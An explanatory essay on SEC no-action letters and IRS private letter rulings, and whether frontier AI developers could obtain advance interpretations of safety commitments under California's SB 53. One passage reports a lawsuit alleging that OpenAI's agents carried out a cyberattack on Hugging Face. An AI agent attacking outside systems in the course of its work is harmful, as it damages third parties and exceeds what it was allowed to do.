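# Advance rulings and no-action letters: could a frontier AI developer get a safety commitment interpreted before release?

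## What is an advance ruling, and what would it settle for a frontier developer?

In an advance ruling, a public authority tells a company in writing, before the company acts, how a rule applies to the facts the company has described. The best-known US examples are the no-action letters of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets, and the private letter rulings of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), each of which applies tax law to one taxpayer's stated facts. The company or person who asks for a ruling is called the requester.

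Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, recently gained a reason to want such answers. They publish promises about how they will handle severe risks, and some of those promises are hard to interpret. Since January 2026, California can penalise a large developer that breaks its own promises.

### Act, hold back or ask

Someone who holds shares that the issuing company never registered with the SEC may not be able to tell whether she can legally sell them. The Securities Act of 1933 generally requires registration before a sale, but it has exceptions, and one might cover her. She can sell and risk enforcement, keep the shares, perhaps needlessly, or describe the planned sale to the SEC's staff and ask whether they would object. In a 1970 recommendation, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies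 on procedure, praised this process because it let stockholders find out readily whether a sale could go ahead without registration.

A company deciding whether to ask for a ruling can compare the average value of asking, acting without asking, and holding back. Suppose the act is worth *B* to the company, the chance that the authority would read the rule against it is *p*, and an adverse reading after the fact would cost *L*. Acting without asking is then worth *B* − *pL* on average, and holding back is worth nothing. Asking costs *c* in fees and delay. If the company goes ahead only on a favourable answer, asking is worth (1 − *p*)*B* − *c* on average. Asking is therefore better than acting without asking when *p*(*L* − *B*) exceeds *c*, and better than holding back when (1 − *p*)*B* exceeds *c*.

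This leaves out a lot, including the chance that the authority answers wrongly or changes its mind. But a fairly robust conclusion is that a company that cares only about money gains nothing by asking unless a mistake would cost it more than the act is worth.

### Guideline, ruling, waiver and licence

A **guideline** is an authority's general explanation of a rule, addressed to everyone the rule covers. The law firm Davis Polk lists compliance guides, speeches and answers to frequently asked questions among the forms that SEC staff guidance takes. A guideline doesn't address any particular company's facts, so a company still has to apply it to its own, and it is often unsure how to do so.

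A **ruling** applies the rules to one company's facts. In most no-action letters, according to the SEC, the staff describe the request, analyse the facts, discuss the law and, if they agree, conclude that they would not recommend enforcement against the requester on those facts. Sometimes they instead send an interpretive letter explaining what a rule means. A no-action letter may not settle that question, because staff may decline to pursue conduct without conceding that it is lawful.

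A **waiver** changes the duty itself. The requester may accept that the rule covers its conduct and ask the authority to lift the duty. The SEC calls this an exemption. Its publication rule (eCFR, *Publication of interpretative, no-action and certain exemption letters and other written communications*) lists requests for an exemption separately from requests for legal advice or a no-action statement, and its Division of Trading and Markets invites written requests for all three (SEC, *Division of Trading and Markets No-Action, Exemptive, and Interpretive Letters*). AI law has waivers too. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), a guide for laboratory staff by Miles Kodama and Michael Chen of the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes the European Union's AI Act as binding on frontier companies above a certain training size unless the European AI Office grants a waiver.

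An authority usually needs a specific legal power to waive a rule, but much less authority to explain how it interprets one. The distinction can still blur, because a letter in which staff commit not to pursue a breach leaves the requester about as free as an exemption would, for as long as staff keep that commitment.

A **licence** is a permission that a company must have before it may act. If the authority doesn't answer, a company that needs a licence has to keep waiting, but one that has asked for a ruling can usually act at its own risk. A ruling concerns what a rule or a promise means, whereas in pre-release review government testers examine what a model can do.

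### Binding on whom?

It is useful to ask whom a ruling binds, which people often leave out when they call one "binding" or "non-binding". There are at least five candidates: the staff who wrote it, the agency they work for, other agencies, the courts, and private plaintiffs.

A no-action letter is one of the weaker forms of assurance. The staff say what they would recommend, but the commissioners, who decide whether to bring a case, make no promise. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission adopted the same form in its *Informal Staff Advice on Regulatory Requirements; Interpretive Order Regarding No-Action Letter Process* (2005), which lets companies ask whether staff would recommend against enforcement over a specific proposed transaction. The SEC also reserves its staff's right to change the positions in earlier letters.

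As SEC chairman, Jay Clayton told the heads of enforcement and inspections to stress to their staff the distinction between staff views and binding rules, Davis Polk reported. Mondaq's *SEC Chair Affirms That Staff Statements Are Non-Binding*, a commentary on Clayton's statement, welcomed the idea that staff should not create binding rules without proper procedure, but said it would be worrying if companies could then no longer obtain no-action relief. The worry makes sense, because a principle that protects companies from informal commands also weakens the informal assurances they ask for.

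An agency can go further and bind itself, so that the ruling restrains the people with the power to sue. That is a much better promise, but it covers only that agency. Another regulator with its own statute can still take a different view of the same conduct.

In court, the judge decides what the law means, but may give weight to an agency's reading or treat a company's honest reliance on a letter as a reason for leniency. Unless a statute provides otherwise, an agency's letter does not extinguish a private plaintiff's claim, because the plaintiff took no part in the exchange between the company and the agency.

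### Why a safety framework now has legal weight

A safety framework is a document a developer publishes to explain how it assesses severe risks and which safeguards it will apply at each level of capability. A safety commitment is a single promise within it, such as applying a named safeguard before releasing any model above a stated threshold. Developers began writing frameworks voluntarily. In the opening findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledged that major companies had already made frameworks an industry practice, but complained that not all companies reported consistently or in enough detail.

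SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, made the practice a duty from 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, which with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

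The framework has to cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose such a risk, the safeguards that follow from the assessment, and how the developer reviews the assessment and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy.

The law requires a large developer to "comply with" its own framework, and Kodama and Chen conclude that the commitments in a framework are legally binding. A developer that fails to follow its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue to recover it. Amendments lowered the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by a committee of the California State Assembly.

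SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model, but the developer doesn't need anyone's approval to deploy. The developer therefore judges first whether it has kept its commitments, and the Attorney General may disagree afterwards. This has already become a problem with the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026).

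SB 53 forbids a large developer to make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, except for statements that it made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The duty to comply with the framework has no such exception, so a developer that reasonably misreads its own commitment could have a defence for saying that it complied but none for failing to comply. Good faith might still lower the penalty, since the amount depends on severity. The missing defence is probably the best legal reason for a developer to want an answer beforehand.

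For a single violation, *L* is at most $1 million, and releasing a frontier model is probably worth far more than that to a company of this size. If the fine were the only loss, the developer would do better to release and argue later. The case for asking first therefore depends on other losses, such as lost trust, suits under other laws, or fines for many violations from one release. The number of violations is hard to estimate because SB 53 does not define a violation.

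### The requester wrote the text

Some of the doubts SB 53 creates are ordinary questions about what a statute's words mean. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, but the statute doesn't define "discover." Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for companies' chief lawyers, recommends that companies define such terms themselves. An advance ruling would suit this question well because a state official would be interpreting a word the legislature chose.

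A safety commitment is different because the developer wrote the text it would be asking the state to interpret. SB 53 prescribes the topics a framework must cover but leaves the thresholds and safeguards to the company, so the Attorney General has no special knowledge of what a phrase in it was supposed to mean. The developer knows what it meant, but also has an interest in the answer. A company that expects to get rulings on its own wording might draft more loosely, hoping for a generous reading later.

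Unlike a taxpayer, the developer can also change the text. Under SB 53, a large developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. A company that doubts whether it can meet a commitment may find it quicker to rewrite the commitment than to ask what it means. The drawback is that the change and its justification are public, whereas a ruling might let the developer keep the promise as it stands. The statute does not specify whether a developer may release a model under the new wording before publishing it.

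Suppose a framework contains the invented sentence "we will apply enhanced monitoring before releasing any model with high cyber capability". A ruling could settle whether a particular monitoring system counts as enhanced, or whether giving the model to a few outside testers counts as releasing it. The second question matters because SB 53 defines "deploy" to exclude access given primarily for development or evaluation, and a framework's use of "release" need not match that definition.

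The requester would state whether the model has high cyber capability, and the authority would assume that the statement is true, so the ruling would not settle that question. In a share sale, the stated facts are things like dates and amounts, but for a frontier model the decisive fact may be the developer's own estimate from its own tests. If that estimate is wrong, the ruling may not protect anyone.

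An interpretation of SB 53 would not settle questions under other laws either. The National Law Review article *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that, among private parties, only whistleblowers who suffer retaliation can sue over non-compliance with the act. But the act's duties add to those under other laws, and it preserves existing rights and remedies under those laws.

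Two suits from November 2026 show how much room that leaves. In one, California Attorney General Rob Bonta is suing OpenAI over a July cyberattack by its agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. The cover of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Bonta alleges, among other things, that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. He seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and no court has yet ruled on the claims, according to the International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

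Private groups can also sue under unfair competition law. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the fund and three other organisations seek an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. A letter from the Attorney General about SB 53 would not by itself stop plaintiffs like these. Nor would it bind officials in New York, where the similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen note that the RAISE Act requires more detailed frameworks than California does.

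### What to ask of any such device

How far a company can rely on an advance ruling depends on whom the ruling binds, how closely the company's conduct must match the facts it stated, and whether and how the authority can revoke the ruling. A prospective revocation removes the ruling's protection only for future conduct, while a retroactive one also removes it for what the company has already done.

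The SEC publishes its staff's letters so other companies can learn from them. But a developer's request might contain trade secrets or describe weaknesses in a safeguard, information that SB 53 lets the developer redact from the documents it publishes under the act.

An advance ruling can affect people other than the developer that requests it. SEC staff sometimes let other parties rely on a no-action letter if their circumstances are substantially similar. A reading of one developer's commitment might not help another in the same way, because their frameworks may use the same word for different things. Users and rival developers may also bear the consequences of a lenient reading they had no chance to contest.

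## How does an SEC no-action letter work, and what does it protect?

On 25 September 2025 the DoubleZero Foundation wrote to the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance about a digital token. On 29 September the division's staff replied that they would not recommend enforcement, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Staff Issues No-Action Relief for DePIN DoubleZero*. *SEC Staff Issues No-Action Letter for DePIN Token Distributions* (Cieplak, Dudek and colleagues, 2025) notes that the staff had not given a no-action letter for such a token since 2020. This short exchange shows what a recipient gets from a no-action letter and what stays uncertain.

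### What DoubleZero asked

The DoubleZero network links spare capacity in privately owned fibre-optic cables so that blockchains, whose computers must constantly exchange data, can avoid the slower public internet. Users pay fees, and the cable owners receive their share in a token called 2Z, according to the New York Law Journal's *No Trouble for DoubleZero*. Separate operators, who keep the network's accounts and calculate what each cable owner has earned, receive newly created 2Z, the article says. The Foundation, a Cayman Islands company, supports the network but told the SEC that it does not manage or operate it.

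The Foundation's lawyers had to consider whether paying people in 2Z amounted to selling them securities. If it did, the Foundation would need to register the offering under section 5 of the Securities Act, and might need to register 2Z itself as a class of equity under section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act. US courts decide such cases with the Howey test, named after a 1946 Supreme Court decision. A scheme is an "investment contract", and therefore a security, if people invest money, in a common enterprise, with a reasonable expectation of profits, from the entrepreneurial or managerial efforts of others. All four elements have to be present, so the lawyers only needed to show that one was missing, and they argued that it was the last.

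The lawyers argued that cable owners earn 2Z through their own work. A cable owner has to install and maintain a link, and software sets the payment by how much that link improves the network. The account-keepers also earn their tokens through work. The lawyers compared both groups to miners, who earn cryptocurrency by doing computations for a blockchain. SEC staff had already said that such mining falls outside the registration rules.

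The secondary market was a harder problem, because anyone paid in 2Z can sell it and might profit if the price rises. The lawyers replied that any rise would come from market forces and the network's growth, not from the Foundation's management. But the Foundation makes grants, helps cable owners join and holds a treasury of tokens to support that growth, so a sceptic could argue that its management role is substantial. In its letter, the Foundation denied that any of this amounted to "management-level decision making" on which token holders rely for profits (quoted in Free Writings & Perspectives, *Division of Corporation Finance Issues No Action Letter to DoubleZero Foundation*, 2025).

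### Preparing a request

The SEC set the format for these requests in 1971 and restated it in *Procedures Applicable to Requests for No-Action and Interpretive Letters* (1980). The writer must cite the exact subsection of the statute, name the company and everyone else involved, and give all the facts needed to reach a conclusion. The request should address the problem at hand, not every situation that might arise. The writer must also explain why there is a problem and give a reasoned opinion on the answer.

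These rules have barely changed. The SEC's Division of Trading and Markets still lists them in its instructions, and encourages lawyers to research existing legal authorities first and include what they find. The requester therefore does most of the legal work and gives the staff a finished argument to accept or reject. This saves the agency time but lets the requester choose how to describe the facts.

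The SEC's Division of Investment Management, which oversees funds and their advisers, lets a requester who doesn't want to be identified start by giving only its lawyer's name, according to an SEC notice. The staff then follow up with the lawyer, so a company can find out how they might react before it attaches its name to a question.

Staff and lawyers also talk before the formal answer. William Lockhart's 1972 study, *SEC No-Action Letters*, reported that oral advice helped lawyers identify the specific problem, often when they were planning a written request. Corporation Finance still offers advice by telephone, and its online form, on the page *Requests for No-Action, Interpretive, Exemptive, and Waiver Letters*, has a field for whether a written request is initial or revised. Lawyers can therefore answer staff questions by revising the letter, so the four days between DoubleZero's letter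 and the reply may understate how long the process took. SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce had invited requests of this kind in February 2025.

The staff can also refuse to give a view. The SEC's *Procedures Utilized by the Division of Corporation Finance for Rendering Informal Advice* (1980) gives three reasons for refusing. The staff may be unable to verify the facts, may worry that people will misapply the answer to slightly different facts, or may have a policy reason for staying silent. It then lists ten off-limits topics, including hypothetical questions and whether one person controls a company.

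The list also included sales of gems, rare books, gold and master recordings. The staff would not say whether such offerings involved securities, because the answer depended heavily on facts they could not check. In 2025 they were willing to answer a fairly similar question about tokens. The first of the three reasons is the one that should worry a frontier developer, because an authority that could not test a model would have the same excuse for not answering a question that depended on how capable the model is.

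### The answer DoubleZero got

Until 1980, Corporation Finance staff restated the facts in each reply before giving their position. They were issuing more than a thousand letters a year, commonly four or more pages long, while filings grew and the number of attorneys fell. So they began attaching a brief statement of their position to the requester's letter instead. The SEC said this did no harm because the requester had already set out all the relevant facts.

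The staff's reply to DoubleZero followed the short form. They wrote that the division "will not recommend enforcement action to the Commission" if the Foundation makes its payments in 2Z without registering them or registering 2Z as a class of equity. They attached two qualifications. The Foundation would be acting "in reliance on your opinion as counsel", which left the legal opinion with its own lawyers, and it would have to make the payments "in the manner and under the circumstances described in your letter". The staff added that different facts or conditions might lead to a different conclusion.

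The staff gave no reasons in the DoubleZero letter. In three earlier token letters, to TurnKey Jet and Pocketful of Quarters in 2019 and to IMVU in 2020, they listed the features that apparently mattered to them, such as having the platform running before any tokens were sold and selling the tokens at a fixed price. Another company could compare its own plan with those features, but with DoubleZero it has to compare its plan with the entire request and guess which parts were decisive. Commissioner Peirce published a statement the same day arguing that the Foundation was paying for work rather than raising money from investors. The staff's reasoning was probably similar, but they did not adopt her argument.

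The staff set no separate conditions, so the facts in the request serve as the conditions, and some of them concern the future. The Foundation told the staff that its public communications "have always been, and always will be" educational and factual. If it later advertised 2Z as an investment, it would depart from the circumstances it described.

Other facts are outside the Foundation's control. It described the account-keepers as unaffiliated and dispersed, which would stop being accurate if one firm came to do most of that work, even though the Foundation had done nothing. It is unclear whether the staff would treat this change as ending the protection, so a careful recipient would ask them again.

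The relief from section 5 is also limited to the two kinds of payment in the request, which is narrower than the headlines suggested. The letter would not cover the Foundation selling tokens from its treasury to raise money.

A no-action letter describes what the staff would recommend and doesn't supply a legal conclusion, but summaries of these letters can overstate them. Cooley, the law firm that advised the Foundation, announced in *DoubleZero Secures No-Action Relief From SEC* (2025) that the letter "clarifies" that the payments are not subject to registration. Fallon, Wink and colleagues (2025) made a similar mistake in *SEC Staff Issues No-Action Letter for Fuse Crypto Token*, which summarizes a letter the staff sent to another token company, Fuse, in November 2025. They wrote that under the letter, transactions in Fuse's tokens "will not be considered to involve securities" requiring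 registration.

### Two other things DoubleZero could have asked for

If the Foundation had wanted a legal conclusion, it could have requested an interpretive letter. If it had feared that the payments were sales of securities, it could have asked for an exemption from registration. The SEC explained in *Informal Guidance Program for Small Entities* (1997) that the Commission, or a division with delegated authority, can grant exemptions from certain requirements and attach conditions to them. The Foundation instead requested a no-action letter, the most limited of the three, perhaps because the staff could grant it without settling how the Howey test applies to every similar network.

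A company can also ask the Commission itself for an informal statement. Under the SEC's *Informal and Other Procedures*, the Commission may give one where the issues are novel or highly complex, but it has complete discretion to refuse.

### Who has promised what

The commissioners have promised nothing, so they could sue DoubleZero over the payments described in its letter. In its 1997 policy statement, the SEC reserved the Commission's right to act contrary to staff advice.

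Read literally, the staff's promise to DoubleZero also covers only Corporation Finance's own recommendations. Corporation Finance writes the letters, but a separate Division of Enforcement investigates possible violations and usually advises the Commission on whether to bring a case. Enforcement has made DoubleZero no promise, and according to the same policy statement, it gives the public no informal guidance.

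In practice, recipients get much more protection. Lockhart found that the Commission treated the assurance in a no-action letter as binding, although no court had decided whether the Commission could legally go back on one. Enforcement staff still felt free to investigate a sale until they had established that it matched the facts in the request. If it did, the letter apparently settled the matter. A recipient can therefore still be investigated, and the letter won't protect it if its request described the sale inaccurately or left out an unfavorable fact.

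### The withdrawal of the proxy-adviser letters

A letter can also fail to protect a recipient who has told the truth and changed nothing. In 2004, staff in the SEC's Division of Investment Management wrote to Egan-Jones Proxy Services and Institutional Shareholder Services, two proxy advisers that recommend how investors should vote their shares. The letters mattered most to investment advisers, who often vote on behalf of clients and must do so in the clients' interest. An investment adviser that followed an independent proxy adviser's recommendations could cite the letters to support its claim that it had met that duty.

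In September 2018 the division withdrew both letters, saying it wanted to "facilitate the discussion" at a roundtable on proxy voting that November. The law firm Carlton Fields objected, in *Use of Non-Binding SEC Staff Guidance Called Into Question*, that people could have had the same discussion with the letters still in place. It inferred that the staff had changed its thinking about proxy advisers in the 14 years since issuing them, which seems the more likely explanation.

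The staff withdrew the letters through an information update, which needed no new statute, rule or court decision. The advisers' duty to their clients stayed the same, but they lost a convenient way of showing that they had met it. They also no longer knew how the staff would respond if they continued the same practice. Their earlier votes did not become unlawful, because the letters had never changed the law.

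On the same day, SEC chairman Jay Clayton used his statement on staff views to direct the divisions to review whether to modify, rescind or supplement their earlier statements. Carlton Fields expected more withdrawals and advised companies to give such guidance less weight, but acknowledged that the staff had until then withdrawn only a very small proportion of their letters.

Some no-action positions end less dramatically. The list kept by Trading and Markets includes the January 2006 withdrawal of a position given to the trading systems OnTrade and NexTrade, next to a new letter to OnTrade with the same date. This looks more like a replacement than a reversal. The list also includes a 2019 letter to Paxos Trust Company that the staff labelled "Time Limited". An expiry date is arguably fairer to the recipient than an open-ended letter that the staff can withdraw, since the company at least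 knows when it will have to ask again.

### The case for writing rules instead

The best-known criticism of no-action letters comes from Lockhart, a law professor who examined the process as a consultant to the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS). For the report that became ACUS's *SEC No Action Letters Under Section 4 of the Securities Act* (1970), he sampled cases and internal records, sent the staff a detailed questionnaire and discussed individual cases with them. The SEC's Division of Corporation Finance was then producing about 5,000 letters a year, roughly 80% of the agency's total.

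Most of these came from one badly defined term, "underwriter". Ordinary shareholders could sell without registering, but underwriters could not, and the Securities Act's definition of an underwriter included anyone who had bought shares from the issuing company "with a view to" distributing them. The staff therefore had to decide what a shareholder had intended when she bought, which they inferred largely from what she did later. If she wanted to sell after six months, they would normally conclude that she had never meant to invest, and refuse a no-action letter. If she had since suffered a severe financial setback that she could not have foreseen, they might accept that she had meant to keep the shares.

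Lockhart was concerned that the staff had considerable discretion and made these decisions using their own interpretations and policies. A refusal could seriously affect someone's finances, and the Commission and the courts had little or no opportunity to review it. No statute or regulation required the staff to answer.

In Recommendation 70-2, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) urged the SEC to put its staff's working standards into rules as far as it could. Where a general rule wasn't feasible, the SEC should consider rules based on illustrative cases, with the reasons for each result. It should also publish important past letters and, once the answers were public, consider telling staff to stop responding to routine questions. Any letters staff still issued should state the facts and the reasons for the conclusion.

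The SEC went some way towards this. Its Rule 144, effective from April 1972, replaced much of the inquiry into state of mind with objective conditions for resale, and the staff stopped writing no-action letters on the resale of securities acquired after that date. By 1980 the division was issuing "more than one thousand" letters a year. The two counts may not cover the same letters, and other things changed during the decade, but a fall of this size suggests that the critics were right about routine questions. One clear rule can probably replace thousands of letters, though Lockhart did not expect Rule 144 to replace all of them. It left "control" undefined, for instance, and he thought people would go on asking for interpretations.

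In 1980, the SEC introduced short replies that were nearly the opposite of what the Administrative Conference had recommended on giving reasons. The unexplained answer DoubleZero received comes from this practice.

### Why people ask anyway

Malcolm Mason, a member of the Conference, wrote a separate statement against the recommendation. He thought the letters were valuable because staff could informally offer "quick, helpful, trustworthy guidance." If staff had to publish facts and reasons that others would use as precedent, he argued, they would hedge everything and eventually be afraid to give informal assurances.

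His prediction was too pessimistic. The SEC adopted a policy of making letters public in October 1970, and ten years later the staff were still writing them in large numbers. But he was right that explanations take time. When the staff were short of time in 1980, they continued to issue letters but with shorter explanations.

Mason's argument is strongest for new technologies, because a rule has to work for companies that nobody has thought of yet, while the staff can answer one company about one plan. The token letters illustrate this. Lynn (2026) describes a letter in which the staff gave relief to MegPrime, whose sponsor would itself manage and market a rewards programme. That fact would have badly weakened DoubleZero's argument, but MegPrime argued instead that its tokens worked like credit card points. In September 2025 it would have been hard to draft a single rule that handled both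 cases sensibly. The critics could still reply that after enough such letters the staff will have made a policy on tokens without a Commission vote.

Companies trust no-action letters, even though the promise is weak, partly because the Commission has generally honoured them and the staff have rarely withdrawn them. The SEC also has a reason to keep honouring them. If it punished a company that had described its plans honestly and stuck to them, lawyers would advise their other clients not to request letters, and the staff would learn about new practices only after something had gone wrong.

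A no-action letter may help even if the SEC takes enforcement action anyway. Under a 1996 statute, a small business facing a penalty can offer guidance an agency gave on the facts the business described as evidence of whether the penalty is reasonable. Lockhart also thought letters might discourage private lawsuits, although they do not prevent them.

But asking for a letter carries a risk. Lockhart reported a staff attorney's view that one defendant's disregard of an unfavourable staff letter may have helped to show that he broke the law wilfully. A company that asks, is refused and goes ahead anyway could therefore be worse off than one that never asked. This risk matters only to a company that would want to proceed despite a refusal, as a developer with a finished model might.

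The trust can also disappear. For years the SEC told the crypto industry to "come in and talk to us", and companies complained that doing so only invited enforcement actions, according to Axios' *SEC issues rare "no-action" letter for crypto token* (2025). The staff issued no letters on digital assets during the Biden administration. The 1971 request rules applied throughout, but a company that sent in a good request in 2023 would have had little reason to expect a favourable answer.

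## How far does an IRS private letter ruling bind the tax authority?

An SEC no-action letter protects its recipient mainly because the agency usually honours such letters. A taxpayer with a private letter ruling can also point to published rules on when the IRS will stand by a ruling and when it will revoke one. If the IRS later decides that the ruling was wrong, it generally doesn't apply its new view to what the taxpayer did in good faith while relying on the ruling. To get this protection, the taxpayer must disclose everything relevant about its plans to the IRS, under penalty of perjury.

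The IRS reissues these rules every year. Revenue Procedure 2026-1, the current version, opens the IRS's *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2025) of 29 December.

### Who may ask

Any taxpayer may request a private letter ruling, but normally only about its own tax. A company can't ask how a deal will affect its customers' taxes, and a trade association ordinarily can't ask on behalf of its members. Lawyers in the IRS's Office of Chief Counsel answer the requests, not the field offices that examine returns. A taxpayer may ask about a planned transaction, or about a completed one if it has not yet filed a return that takes a position on it.

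The IRS will not rule on hypothetical situations or alternative plans, so a company has to choose its deal before it asks. It ordinarily refuses if its examiners or a court is already considering the same issue in the taxpayer's earlier returns. It generally refuses to give "comfort" rulings on questions that published law already answers clearly. The IRS charges a fee and keeps lists of subjects on which it won't rule.

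A company can ask for a meeting before it requests a ruling, but it must identify itself and intend to make the request. This is stricter than the practice in the SEC's Division of Investment Management, where a lawyer can begin without naming the client. Nothing the IRS lawyers say at the meeting binds the IRS. If the company never sends its request, the lawyers may tell the officials who examine its returns what they thought of the issue.

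### Facts under penalty of perjury

The request must contain a complete statement of the facts, including the business reasons for the transaction, with copies of the relevant contracts. The taxpayer must also explain how the facts bear on the question, and can't leave the important ones only in an attachment.

The taxpayer declares under penalties of perjury that, to the best of its knowledge, the request contains all the relevant facts and they are true. Its lawyer can't sign this declaration. For a corporation, the IRS requires the signature of an officer who knows the facts personally and whose duties go beyond obtaining the ruling. Under a similar rule for safety commitments, someone who knew how the developer had tested its model would be responsible for the account of those tests.

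A taxpayer that wants a particular answer can add a short summary of the facts it thinks are decisive. If the IRS lawyers accept the summary, they usually include it in the ruling. A similar summary in DoubleZero's letter would have helped other companies, which had to guess which of the stated facts had persuaded the SEC's staff.

The IRS is less strict about disclosure of law than of facts. The taxpayer must supply the authorities that support its view and identify any pending legislation that could affect the transaction, but the IRS only "strongly" encourages it to disclose contrary authorities. In complex or novel cases, if the taxpayer neither discloses any nor states that there are none, the IRS may ask it to do one or the other, and may refuse to rule if it doesn't. The difference is sensible because IRS lawyers can find a contrary court decision themselves, but they can't easily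 find a side agreement that the taxpayer has left out.

### The conference and the right to withdraw

Within 21 days of receiving the request, the responsible branch contacts the taxpayer. Where possible, its representative indicates whether to expect a favourable ruling, an adverse one or none. If the ruling seems unlikely to be fully favourable, the representative explains whether minor changes to the transaction would help. These early opinions don't bind the IRS, but they let a company change its plan while that is still easy.

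The taxpayer has a right to one conference with the branch, normally held if an adverse decision looks likely. Someone with authority to sign the ruling attends. IRS officials explain their tentative decision and reasons, and the taxpayer can respond. The taxpayer has no right to appeal to a more senior official, but the IRS will offer another conference if it later proposes an adverse decision on grounds not yet discussed.

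After the conference, the branch representative tells the taxpayer the conclusion orally. If it is adverse, the taxpayer has ten calendar days to withdraw the request. If the taxpayer does not withdraw it, the IRS normally issues the adverse ruling.

Withdrawing a ruling request prevents an adverse ruling, but the IRS keeps the correspondence and exhibits. It also generally sends a memorandum, which may include its views on the issue, to the officials who examine the taxpayer's returns. It usually doesn't send one if the taxpayer states in writing that it has abandoned the transaction, or if the IRS lawyers had not yet formed an adverse opinion. The memorandum therefore matters most for a company that withdraws after learning that the IRS would rule against it, then goes ahead with the transaction.

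Asking for a ruling therefore involves fees and delay, and also makes an examiner more likely to notice the problem if the company proceeds despite an unfavourable answer. Lockhart described a similar danger at the SEC, where disregarding an unfavourable letter might help to prove wilfulness, but the IRS routinely warns its examiners as part of the procedure.

### What an examiner checks

A taxpayer "ordinarily may rely" on its ruling. The taxpayer must attach the ruling to any relevant return, or identify it in an electronic return. IRS lawyers also send a copy to the examining division.

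An examiner then checks four things:

- whether the return correctly reflects the ruling's conclusions
- whether the taxpayer described the controlling facts accurately
- whether it carried out the transaction substantially as proposed
- whether the law has changed for the relevant period

An IRS examiner should apply the ruling unless something is wrong. An examiner who thinks the IRS should revoke or modify the ruling can't ignore it without first referring the matter to the Chief Counsel's lawyers. This is a major advantage over DoubleZero's letter, which put no such restraint on the SEC's Division of Enforcement.

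The lawyers who write a ruling don't normally investigate the facts. In a ruling on tax credits for solar equipment, the IRS (2019) stated that it had not verified the taxpayer's material and that examiners could do so later. The taxpayer therefore bears the risk of errors in the facts it submits, while the IRS takes on much of the risk that its own legal analysis is wrong.

### When revocation reaches back

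The IRS can revoke a ruling if it finds an error or if the ruling no longer matches the agency's views. It can do this by writing to the taxpayer, issuing a regulation or publishing a new position. A new statute or a Supreme Court decision can also displace a ruling, but a proposed regulation has no effect.

If the IRS revokes a private letter ruling, the revocation applies to every tax year the IRS can still reopen, unless it decides otherwise. Under section 7805(b)(8) of the tax code, available on govinfo, the Treasury Secretary "may prescribe the extent, if any" to which a ruling applies without retroactive effect. A regulation reproduced in Tax Notes' *Sec. 301.7805-1 Rules and regulations* gives the Commissioner of Internal Revenue a similar power over rulings. Neither provision requires the Secretary or the Commissioner to use that power, so the statute alone doesn't guarantee a taxpayer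 any protection.

The protection comes from the IRS announcing how it will generally use that power.

| Situation | Normal effect on past conduct |
|---|---|
| The taxpayer misstated or omitted a controlling fact | The revocation is retroactive |
| The facts at the time of the transaction differed materially from those in the ruling | The revocation is retroactive |
| The controlling facts changed during a continuing action | The revocation is retroactive |
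| The taxpayer acted before it received the ruling | The taxpayer has no protection for that conduct |
| The IRS changed its view but the law stayed the same, and the taxpayer had relied in good faith on a ruling about a proposed transaction and would lose from a retroactive change | The revocation is for the future only |

The word "generally" leaves the IRS some discretion in the last case. The taxpayer can ask the IRS to limit the retroactive effect and can have a conference about that request. If the IRS revokes a ruling retroactively by letter, it must explain why, except in fraud cases. The IRS could also change its policy in a later annual revision, because Congress left the choice to the agency.

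Some rulings cover a continuing series of actions. Suppose the IRS rules that a taxpayer doesn't owe income tax on certain regular payments, and later revokes the ruling. The taxpayer ordinarily wouldn't owe tax on payments received between the ruling and the revocation, but the ruling wouldn't protect later ones.

Keeping an AI model on the market is also a continuing action. Under a similar rule, a developer that had described its model accurately would be protected until the authority changed its interpretation, and would then have to comply with the new one. But if later tests showed that the model was much more capable than the developer had stated, the developer might lose its protection for the past as well. This could happen even if the mistake was honest, because the IRS's rule on materially different facts doesn't depend on bad faith.

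### How the solar ruling ended

The 2019 ruling on solar credits went to an energy group with two subsidiaries that had built their own solar installations. The group had claimed a tax credit worth 30% of the installations' cost. It then changed its accounting method so that more of its shared overhead counted towards that cost, which implied a larger credit. If the change added $10 million to the cost, for example, the credit would rise by $3 million.

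Treasury regulations generally allow the credit only for the first year equipment is in service, and that year had passed. The group wanted to claim the additional credit on an amended return for the year of the accounting change instead. The IRS agreed, reasoning that the change left the group with the cost figure it would have had if it had always used the new method. It gave no opinion on whether the group had made the accounting change properly or calculated the amounts correctly.

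On 4 February 2026, the IRS (2026) revoked this ruling in PLR 202619016. Its only explanation was that it was "reconsidering its position". It did not accuse the group of misstating anything, identify a change in the law or set out a new view of the credit. It cited its policy on good-faith reliance and did not make the revocation retroactive. The group therefore kept the benefit of the ruling for credits it had already claimed, although the revocation might matter if it wanted to use the same argument again.

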